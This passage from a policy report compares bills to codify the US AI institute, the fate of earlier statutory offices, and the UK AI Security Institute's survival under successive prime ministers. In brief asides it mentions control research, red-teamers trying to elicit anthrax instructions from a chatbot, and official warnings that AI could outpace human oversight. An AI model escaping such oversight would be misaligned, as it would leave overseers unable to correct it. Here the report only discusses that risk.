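Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a much more ambitious discussion draft in June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would make the institute something close to a regulator. The institute would license private auditors to inspect the largest AI developers twice a year, and it would receive the developers' reports of serious incidents. It could refer violations to the attorney general, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day.

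Two weeks later Obernolte introduced a smaller bill that dealt only with the institute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have the institute test models, under voluntary agreements, for risks to national and economic security, including cyberattack and biological weapons. It expressly gives the director no power to regulate. The draft of 16 June doesn't use the word "safety", though it covers interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

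| | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | NIST | Commerce Department, with no requirement to stay in NIST | NIST, with an optional study of moving it |
| Main work | Voluntary best practices | Testing, and oversight of licensed auditors | Voluntary testing for security risks |
| Director | No separate post; NIST's director is responsible | Chosen by the commerce secretary | Chosen by the commerce secretary through the head of NIST |
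| Experts hired outside the normal rules | A separate section expands hiring powers | No limit | Up to 15 |
| Money authorized | No sum in the section on the institute | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 |
| End date | None in the section on the institute | Three years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

The special hiring power matters because a small office has to compete with AI companies for staff. Under either House text, the secretary could ignore the usual rules on appointments and pay an expert as much as the vice president earns. The larger draft would also remove an existing limit of 15 such hires at NIST.

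These protections are weak by the standards of Moe's theory of political insulation. None of the three texts gives the institute's director a fixed term or protection against dismissal, or requires Senate confirmation. The larger draft does list 27 duties, the kind of detailed mandate Moe would expect. But a director with little money would have to neglect most of them, so a new administration could redirect the institute by choosing which ones to pursue.

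The end dates weaken the House texts further. If the larger draft became law on 1 January 2027, the institute's statutory basis would expire on 1 January 2030, less than a year after the next president takes office. The smaller bill would protect it until January 2032. After either date the institute could continue, but without a basis in law, as it does now. An end date makes a bill easier for sceptics to accept and obliges Congress to review a law on a fast-changing subject, but it also means that advocates would have to persuade Congress again.

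The larger draft would let the director charge fees to the largest developers and to the licensed auditors, and spend the money without waiting for an appropriation. This provision offers more protection than anything in the other two, because a hostile Congress would find it much harder to cut off an office's funding if the office had its own income. However, the fees could only recover the institute's costs, and the director would have to set them by regulation. The institute would also depend on the companies it examines for part of its budget, as well as for access to their models.

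### Why the figure stayed at $20 million

The House Science Committee approved the smaller bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. It also added three subjects that matter to AI safety researchers: standards for AI agents, research on explaining what models do, and trends in AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. Democrats proposed all three, and the committee accepted each by voice vote.

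It was less willing to settle the institute's funding. Obernolte called the $20 million a year in his own bill "insufficient" and offered amendments to provide $100 million and to remove the limit of 15 special hires, but he withdrew both. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations and loan repayment, which probably concerned the institute's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund.

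The committee's Republican chairman, Babin, told members in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that he fully supported the increase and that the right figure might be higher still. But he wanted to authorize the institute in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". He didn't say what might undermine it. House Republican leaders have in the past asked committees to match new authorizations with cuts elsewhere. Such a rule would explain his caution, since $100 million in cuts is harder to find than $20 million. Obernolte said he withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. He expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

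The lower figure is still twice the institute's current appropriation, but it is only a ceiling, and a different committee writes the Commerce Department's annual spending bill. That committee had already approved its 2027 bill in May by 32 votes to 28, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The May vote covered the whole department and several other agencies, so it is little evidence of what members think of the institute. The unanimous vote in June is also weak evidence of how hard they would resist cuts to the institute, because it didn't commit any money.

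### What the smaller bill would have changed in 2026

The AI Security and Innovation Act would have prevented few of the institute's troubles that year, even if Congress had passed it in time. It would have given the commerce secretary three months after enactment to appoint a qualified director. That deadline doesn't cover later vacancies, so officials could still have dropped Collin Burns and left the post empty after Chris Fall resigned.

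The bill also would not have ruled out the pause in publishing model reviews. Under the bill, the director "may" publish an evaluation but doesn't have to, and can release a company's confidential information only with its consent. A director who wanted to resist the White House could have cited the clause on publication, but the secretary could then have appointed someone else.

The bill might have helped more when officials were deciding whether to restrict Anthropic's models. Both House texts require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. They also let the director send advice directly to the National Security Council and the president's science office. Fall would have had a right to attend formal meetings, although no law could have included him in every conversation Bessent or Wiles had with the president.

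The bill's best protection for the institute may be its annual reporting requirement. Every year the secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about the institute's budget, its goals and any shortage of skilled staff. The report could serve as a "fire alarm" of the kind McCubbins and colleagues describe, alerting members of Congress if the institute was shrinking.

The bill would also prevent federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's activity using information about it that the company had given the institute. That should make voluntary testing more attractive to companies, and access to companies is the part of the foothold that has grown most under Trump. But a regulator might be unable to act on a danger that the institute had discovered in a company's data.

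### The price of overriding state laws

Obernolte and Trahan's larger draft combined codification with a much more divisive proposal. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Lawyers call this preemption, meaning that federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

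Supporters of an override want developers to follow one set of rules instead of fifty. Republicans had been pursuing an override for some time, and *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes an attempt in November 2025. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that, less than a week after the draft came out, the White House was offering to support laws on children's online safety, digital imitations of real people and age checks in return for an override. Advocates of the institute therefore had competition, since Republicans could get their override by giving Democrats something else.

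The draft lost support among both safety advocates and industry. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that by September the override of state laws had made the measure unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats. Cantwell, who sponsors the Senate bill to codify the institute, opposes replacing state laws with a federal standard that is too weak. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the audits annoyed part of the industry.

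The timing gives the safety advocates a good reason to object. If the draft became law on 1 January 2027 and the override took effect at once, the largest developers would have until January 2028 to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to hire auditors. The duty to publish would expire in January 2030. States would have given up their own rules for three years in exchange for two years of the main federal ones, and a new president would be in charge of enforcement for most of the second year.

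The draft did let state attorneys general receive the incident reports if they chose to, and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. States could therefore enforce the rules if an administration didn't want to do so, but this wouldn't stop Congress from letting the rules expire.

Proposing the institute's legal basis separately from the override seems to have helped. The bill that dealt only with the institute won a unanimous vote in the Science Committee within three weeks of the draft's release, while the wider package never had enough support to advance. But the package also included mandatory audits and large fines, either of which could have stopped it on its own.

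### State laws as footholds outside Washington

The federal draft borrowed heavily from the states whose laws it would have suspended. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that its rules for frontier models closely track California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois. So a measure that succeeds in a state can become the model for a federal one, even one meant to displace it.

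A new president can't revoke a state law, which makes such laws attractive to someone worried about political transitions. The people who enforce them answer to voters in states such as California or New York. State laws also do some work that the institute has stopped doing. Laws like California's make the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so the public gets some information even while the federal government withholds its reviews of American models. But that information comes from the developers, and an outside test is better evidence than a company's account of itself.

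States also can't replace the institute's testing. They have no comparable agreements to test models before release, and they can't run the classified tests that the federal government uses to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. State governments have transitions of their own. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, leaves office in January 2027 because of term limits, and his successor will inherit SB 53.

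The larger danger to these laws is Congress, which could suspend all of them with a single act. That makes the proposed bargain a poor one for anyone who expects to lose the next presidential election. It would exchange several footholds under separate political control for one whose director can be fired at will by the president's commerce secretary. Someone who expects to win, or who thinks state officials lack the skill to supervise frontier developers, could reasonably accept it.

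### Letters from both parties

Members of Congress have also tried to influence the institute without passing a law. In June 2026, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the institute keep publishing. Senate Democrats and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, sent letters in August.

The letters show that the institute has defenders in both parties, which is a condition of autonomy in Carpenter's theory of reputation. These defenders may want somewhat different things from the institute, since Budd had praised its work on Chinese models in particular. The letters do not oblige officials to do anything, and they seem to have had little effect on the publishing pause.

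### Where the bills stand in December 2026

No bill to codify the institute is known to have passed either house of Congress by early December 2026.

| Measure | Last known step |
|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Reintroduced in the Senate on 26 February |
| Great American AI Act | Released as a discussion draft on 4 June |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by the House Science Committee on 25 June |
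| FRONTIER Act | Sent to two House committees on 23 July |
| Annual defence bill | Still before Congress on 2 November |

AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on Obernolte's smaller bill after the committee vote. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the larger draft, has three sponsors from each party and would require audits, risk plans and incident reports from the biggest developers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, calls this a uniform national standard, so the dispute over state laws continues with the new bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no progress on the bill by early September.

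A Senate group that included the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was working on an AI safety bill, largely because a researcher at Anthropic had resigned, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Kennedy, a Republican senator with his own AI bill, thought Congress probably couldn't pass one even in the weeks after the November elections, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

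Trump objected to restrictions on companies, and Obernolte's smaller bill contains none, so it may have a better chance than the more ambitious measures. But other bills would give the same work to other departments. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control. Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model to be shut down. Trahan has argued for the Commerce Department, where the public can see the work, over what she called "the national security apparatus". If Congress chose another department, the institute could lose its most important task even if it had a basis in law.

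The annual defence bill is another possible route, because Congress almost always passes one and members attach unrelated measures to it. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which both House texts would amend, became law as part of a defence bill. By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Senators had tried to add an exemption from competition law for AI (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In November, industry groups were still lobbying to add a law on sharing information about cyber threats (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A legal basis for the institute could be added in the same way, but no one is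 known to have added one.

Whatever the result of the November elections, the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Obernolte and his colleagues could reintroduce their bill, as Young and Cantwell did theirs, but the unanimous vote of June 2026 would not carry over. A new committee would have to approve the bill again, and the institute would meanwhile depend on the commerce secretary's goodwill.

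## What became of earlier US offices for technology and pandemic risk

Congress has not written the US institute into law, but it has done so for three earlier offices: the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, the National AI Initiative Office in 2021 and the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022. All three statutes are still in force. But the Office of Technology Assessment has had no staff since 1996, the pandemic office was empty for about a year, and it is hard to tell whether anyone still works at the AI office. A fourth body, the health security directorate on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, did much the same work as the pandemic office without a statute.

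### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to judge new technologies on the word of the agencies that wanted money for them. Chuck Mosher, a Republican, told the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch's experts. That year a Democratic Congress and a Republican president created the Office of Technology Assessment to give legislators their own advice, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*.

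The office had more of the protections Moe describes than any of the bills would give the US institute. Its board consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed a director for up to six years but could dismiss one early. Federal agencies had to give the office any information it asked for. Its budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, when it could employ up to 143 people as well as contractors. It produced about 750 reports and papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

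In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years. Their leaders announced that they would abolish the Office of Technology Assessment as part of the Contract With America, their campaign programme of tax cuts and smaller government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* records that the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service could take over many of the office's duties. In a speech, Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own spending, also argued that the office duplicated other agencies' work, though he conceded that it had "done a good job".

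Other complaints were much older. Reports commonly took 18 months to two years, so some arrived after Congress had voted. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence in space, though it praised the office's quality control. Senator Jesse Helms repeated the charge of bias in 1988. The office's budget kept growing during these years, so the complaints alone can't explain the closure. The difference in 1995 was a majority that believed the complaints and wanted to show voters it would cut its own costs first.

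Some Republicans tried to save the work of the Office of Technology Assessment. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service, which Henry Hyde said would cut 50 of 190 jobs and about a third of the budget. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the House adopted a transfer of functions, but the committee thought a merger would harm the research service. Congress then passed a bill that provided $3.6 million to close the office. Bill Clinton vetoed it because he thought Congress should not fund itself before the rest of the government, but he signed an identical bill weeks later.

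Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so reopening the office required only an appropriation. In 2001 Representative Rush Holt introduced a bill to authorize $20 million a year, which had 87 co-sponsors but died in committee. In 2016 the House rejected a much smaller proposal, for $2.5 million, by 223 votes to 179, and similar proposals failed in 2011, 2014, 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the House passed a bill with $6 million for the office, but the final law did not include the money.

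These attempts failed partly because many Republicans still thought the office had been biased, and partly because Congress had found a substitute. From 2002 it paid the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, to carry out technology assessments. GAO published only 16 in the next 18 years, but in 2019 it set up a dedicated team of 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140. That made it harder to rebut the old criticism that the technology office duplicated work done elsewhere. A National Academy of Public Administration panel studied Congress's need for scientific advice in 2019 but didn't consider reopening the office. One member, Michael McCord, doubted that support for the office would last, since Congress had declined to revive it for about 25 years.

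GAO had funding for this work for a quarter of a century, but no statute required it. Congress gave its instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills, which don't have the force of law. Over the same period, the Office of Technology Assessment still had a statute but received no money.

### Two pandemic offices in the White House

Barack Obama created the NSC's health security directorate in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It had no legal basis of its own, because presidents organise the NSC staff largely as they like. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, folded it into a larger directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Briefly's *How Trump Threw Out the Pandemic Playbook* calls this a termination, while Trump administration officials called it a merger that kept the work going. Biden restored a separate directorate on his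 first day in office, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Congress wanted something more permanent, so in 2022 it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute, in response to the government's mistakes over COVID-19. Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general and surgeon, led both the new office and the NSC directorate, according to HSToday. The office took over from the White House teams that had handled COVID-19 and mpox. By early 2025 it was coordinating the response to bird flu, with regular meetings where agencies shared their plans.

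Reported staff numbers for the office differ, perhaps because the counts were made at different dates or some include people on loan from other agencies. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 in 2024, TIME counted 18 just before Trump's second inauguration, and Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, for CNN, gives about 20. TIME expected more than half of the staff to be gone by Inauguration Day. The rest had left by mid-2025, and nobody replaced them.

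Sources disagree on whether the office had a director that year. Several outlets reported in February that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert and former head of an army research institute, and the health policy group KFF listed him as director. But Think Global Health reports that the appointment never happened and that Parker instead ran the NSC directorate, with a small team left over from the Biden administration. This account is more detailed and would explain the other reports. If it is right, the office that Congress had created went more than 17 months without a director. Parker resigned in July 2025, which left the NSC directorate empty too.

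In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House put one person back in each office. Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department, took over the pandemic office, and the epidemiologist Rachel Idowu returned to the NSC. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) lists two employees in the pandemic office, probably including Idowu. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to restore the White House's capacity.

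A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils, including the NSC, were handling pandemic preparedness together. That is possible, but a missed deadline in one of Trump's own policies suggests that much of the work stopped. In 2025 he ordered a pause on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and gave the White House science office up to 180 days to issue new guidelines. More than a year later, the office had not released them. A former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible. The departing staff had left the NSC a playbook for responding to outbreaks, but former officials weren't sure whether anyone followed it.

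There is stronger evidence that the pandemic office emptied than for why it did. Many of its staff belonged to the outgoing administration and would have left anyway, so the new president could empty the office by not replacing them. The spokesperson also called Biden's approach of lockdowns and vaccine mandates "damaging", which suggests that the office's association with COVID-19 policy made it unwelcome. Most of the critics are former officials, some of whom worked in the office.

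These two offices are close to a controlled comparison because they covered the same subject and had the same leader under Biden and the same president after him, but only one was established by statute. After Biden, the NSC directorate kept a senior director until July 2025, while the statutory office apparently had no leader in that time. A year later, each had one person. The statute may have kept a vacant post available for Brenner, but the White House filled Idowu's post at about the same time without a statute.

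### The National AI Initiative Office

Of the four offices, the National AI Initiative Office is the closest in subject to the US institute. The law that created it was part of a defence bill that Trump vetoed, partly because the bill left social media companies' legal protections in place. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. Trump's officials opened the office days before he left power and presented it as the next step in his own AI strategy, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *The White House Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office*.

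The office survived its first change of president, and its founding director, the computer scientist Lynne Parker, stayed on under Biden until 2022. This is only modest evidence that a statute protects an office, because Biden had little reason to close one that coordinated AI research. The leadership then changed repeatedly. Wade Shen was director by October 2023, the law and technology scholar Deirdre Mulligan also held the post, and Karen Kornbluh, a former ambassador, was the last director under Biden. According to Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*, she led the implementation of Biden's AI order from the office. When Trump revoked the order, he therefore also ended much of the office's work.

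It is less clear how the office fared after the second change of president. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in September, still lists it among ten bodies that oversee or advise on federal AI. But GAO relied largely on laws, charters and websites, and the White House science office, which houses the AI office, declined to meet its auditors and sent written comments instead. The report gives no staff numbers and doesn't name a director. Lynne Parker returned to the science office in a different role in January 2025 and left within the year. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank, asked the administration to "fully resource" the AI office, which suggests that it lacked resources.

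In January 2026, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* set out plans to renew the 2020 act. Its passage on the science office's duty to coordinate the national AI initiative did not mention the office Congress had created to do that coordinating.

The wording of the law allows this kind of neglect. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office*, the head of the science office must "establish or designate" the AI office, so giving the title to an existing team would be enough. The AI office must have "sufficient staff", some of whom may be on loan from other agencies, but the section sets no minimum number and specifies no funding. The initiative that the office serves also expires in January 2031.

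Trump's own administration opened the office, and he had kept other AI policies from his first term, so hostility to a rival's creation can't explain what happened. More likely, other people took over the office's role. By statute, its director is the government's point of contact on AI for industry, but in 2025 Lutnick gave the US institute a similar job, covering testing and research. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) says that the White House's AI portfolio went to Jay Clayton in October 2026, and that his task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

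### The four offices compared

In the table below, "access" means the ability to get information, and cooperation from those who hold it, since none of these offices depended on tests of companies' AI models. The grades are rough, and "unclear" means there is too little public evidence to assign a grade.

| Part | Technology Assessment, 1996 | NSC health directorate, July 2026 | Pandemic office, July 2026 | AI Initiative Office, early 2026 |
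|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Strong: 1972 statute, never repealed | None of its own | Strong: 2022 statute | Fair: statute, but the initiative ends in 2031 |
| Mandate and name | Strong: unchanged in law | Weak: the president can rewrite it | Fair: unchanged in law, but three councils share the work | Fair: unchanged in law, but others do similar work |
| Money | None after February | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear: no sum in its statute |
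| Staff | None | Weak: one known specialist | Weak: one official on loan | Unclear: no published number |
| Access | None in practice | Fair: close to the president's security advisers | Weak: one person to deal with every agency | Unclear |
| Influence | None | Unclear | Weak: little sign of new policy | Weak: other officials lead on AI |

A strong legal basis is a poor guide to whether an office still functions. The Office of Technology Assessment kept all its legal powers, including the right to demand information from agencies, but employed nobody who could use them. This case alone shows that a statute does not guarantee that an office will keep functioning. The pandemic office is a second clear case. The AI Initiative Office may be a third, but it could have a small, active staff that the government seldom mentions.

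Four cases can't show how often statutory offices fail, and these four are familiar partly because something went wrong. Offices that run smoothly attract less attention. The cases also can't show what would have happened without the statutes. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, might never have lasted 23 years as an informal committee staff. The four cases are therefore compatible with Lewis's finding that statutory agencies are less likely to end, although a count of formal endings would treat both the pandemic office and the AI Initiative Office as survivors.

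The survival of a fifth office, the Congressional Budget Office, suggests that an office is safer when those in power depend on its work. Congress created it by statute in 1974, two years after the Office of Technology Assessment, and the Republican majority of 1995 kept it. Committees rely on its estimates of what their bills would cost, so closing it would have disrupted the majority's own plans. Legislators could vote without a technology assessment, and often did, because many arrived too late.

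## The UK AI Security Institute under successive prime ministers

The UK institute has no statute of its own either, but it has gained standing under three prime ministers. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it and renamed it, and his Labour successor, Andy Burnham, brought it into the centre of government in July 2026. The institute continued testing frontier models through both the change of party and the change of Labour leader.

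### From Sunak's taskforce to a Labour government

In April 2023 Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, hired researchers from universities and AI companies. That November, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created earlier that year.

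The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described a research body that would inform regulation but not regulate. Its staff would study the most advanced models, including those that anyone can download, so that progress in AI didn't take ministers by surprise. They would share their evidence and technical tools with policymakers in Britain and abroad. The institute's scope included both safety and security from the start.

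Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute in place. Its ministers did not order a review like Trump's, which covered everything officials had done under Biden's AI order. Labour had campaigned for stricter rules on AI companies than Sunak wanted, so it had at least as much use as he did for a team that understood the companies' models.

### What the new name changed

On 14 February 2025, less than a month after Trump's inauguration, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would not focus on freedom of speech. He also announced a team on criminal misuse of AI, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the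 AI Now Institute criticised the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and intelligence uses of AI. It argued that frontier models can themselves threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

Bias testing is the clearest loss from the institute's remit. The 2023 plans included tests for biased outputs, but the AI Security Institute now describes its evaluations as covering risks to "national security and public safety". It also lists research on two central concerns of AI safety, alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend) and control (limiting the damage a model could do if alignment failed). A minister's answer to a parliamentary question in October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, likewise listed risks from autonomous systems alongside cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons,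 and crime.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still described the institute's work as "safety and security research" and said that its staff had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. Its researchers also published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, a subject that has as much to do with politics and consumer protection as with security.

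The institute also continued its more obviously security-related work. When a reporter visited in May 2026, four of its experts were trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The British renaming seems to have harmed safety work less than the American one four months later, which came with a new main aim of helping industry. But a list of publications is weak evidence about priorities, because the institute could have moved half its researchers from alignment to crime and still produced the same kinds of report in different proportions.

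### Burnham abolishes the parent department

On 22 July 2026, within weeks of taking office, Burnham broke up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI went with it.

The rest of DSIT's work fared less well. Nearly two months later, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers hadn't yet assigned some policy areas to a department, and that some staff were still waiting to hear where they would work. Investment in AI went to the business department, and cybersecurity went to the department that also oversees culture and sport. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works across two departments,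 though he also attends Cabinet.

Sunak created both DSIT and the institute in 2023, and neither had an act of Parliament to protect it. Labour kept both for two years. Burnham then abolished the department, which had a seat in Cabinet and a much larger staff, and moved the institute, a small research office, closer to himself. By Lewis's rule for counting the deaths of agencies, the institute survived.

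When the institute posted its letter to Burnham on its website on 30 November, the foot of the page still described the institute as part of DSIT, which Burnham had abolished four months earlier.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The best evidence of the institute's influence is the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The next day, Burnham read two passages from it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who raised the subject, published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

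The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that evidence suggested this was speeding up development. They believed AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed that they were "highly uncertain". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

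Burnham was less cautious than the directors. In the passage he read from their letter, they called the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement highly uncertain. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham then added that it had come "a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes that remark to the letter.

Alongside the advice, and perhaps because of it, he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. He wants the agreement in place during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the institute is to propose international standards for the talks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he had also asked the institute to publish the letter.

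By then, the US institute had been under instruction for months to stop publishing most of its reviews of models. But the letter is a weak test of British openness, because a public warning from his own experts helped Burnham, who had said in September that AI would be at the top of his G20 agenda. He also told the committee that his change of tone came partly from talking to AI companies and other leaders. A stronger test would be a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious flaw in a model that ministers had just bought for the health service.

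### The people in charge

Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who signed the letter, had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street but went on to run the institute under Sunak's opponents. In Washington, Collin Burns reportedly lost the equivalent job because of his past at Anthropic.

Jade Leung provided more continuity. She came from OpenAI, helped set up the institute and became its chief technology officer. While in that post, she was also the prime minister's AI adviser, first under Starmer and then under Burnham. With both jobs, she could explain a test result to the prime minister without going through a department. Nobody at the US institute could do the same with the president in 2026.

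That arrangement depended on one person and ended in September 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung gave up both full-time posts because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government promised to find another adviser but did not name one at the time.

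The institute has had other leadership changes. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. By November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell were in charge. The institute therefore lost a director and its leading technologist within about fourteen months. Turnover at roughly the same rate did a lot of damage in Washington but less in London, perhaps because Leung stayed on in another role and because ministers had no quarrel with the people leaving.

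### Money and staff

One report puts the UK institute's budget at about eight times that of the US institute, or about $80 million a year based on a US budget of $10 million. Another, which counts the American loan, puts it at almost six times, or nearly $90 million based on a US budget of $15 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million into $161 million, and at that rate the British budget is about £60 million to £67 million a year. This is close to the think tank IFP's estimate that the US institute would need at least $84 million a year to do everything Trump's AI Action Plan asks of it.

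On 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. The announcement doesn't give the period the funding covers. The money would add £40 million a year over three years, an increase of 60% or more, or £24 million a year over five.

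Larger sums in government statements are easy to mistake for the institute's own.

| Sum | What it is for | Period |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Sunak's taskforce, which became the institute | Initial funding, announced in 2023 |
| About £60–67 million | The institute's budget, as implied by press comparisons | One year |
| £120 million | Additional money for the institute | Not stated |
| £165 million | A biosecurity programme, including a new laboratory | Not stated |
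| £500 million | Testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils | Not stated |

Burnham's office put the security spending in the Budget at £500 million, which probably includes the £120 million. His office also counted £200 million from the previous Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. A multi-year budget gives a British office some protection that a yearly American appropriation doesn't, though a new chancellor can reopen the budget.

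Official staff figures are vaguer. According to its website, the institute has over 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan gave almost the same figure in October 2026. Transformer reported in July that the institute had more than three times as many staff as the US institute.

The difference in size seems to affect what the testers find. OpenAI published a safety document when it released GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published one when it released Mythos and Fable. Transformer found that both documents listed several weaknesses that British testers had discovered, and none credited to American testers.

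### Four explanations for its survival

The simplest explanation for the institute's survival is that the parties agreed on it. Labour ministers never treated it as a Conservative project, and Burnham gave Sunak credit for it before the Liaison Committee, calling the institute "a global asset". This is close to the truce in de Figueiredo's model. But there has not yet been a government that thought the institute was a mistake. The next general election is due by August 2029, and a winning party that wanted to close the institute could do so without a vote in Parliament.

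A permanent civil service also helped, because the officials who ran the institute kept their posts after the 2024 election. That continuity is especially valuable now that the institute is close to the prime minister. Being in the White House would be much riskier for the US institute's staff. But DSIT had permanent civil servants too, and Burnham abolished it. A permanent civil service therefore better explains why work continues after a reorganisation than which offices survive one.

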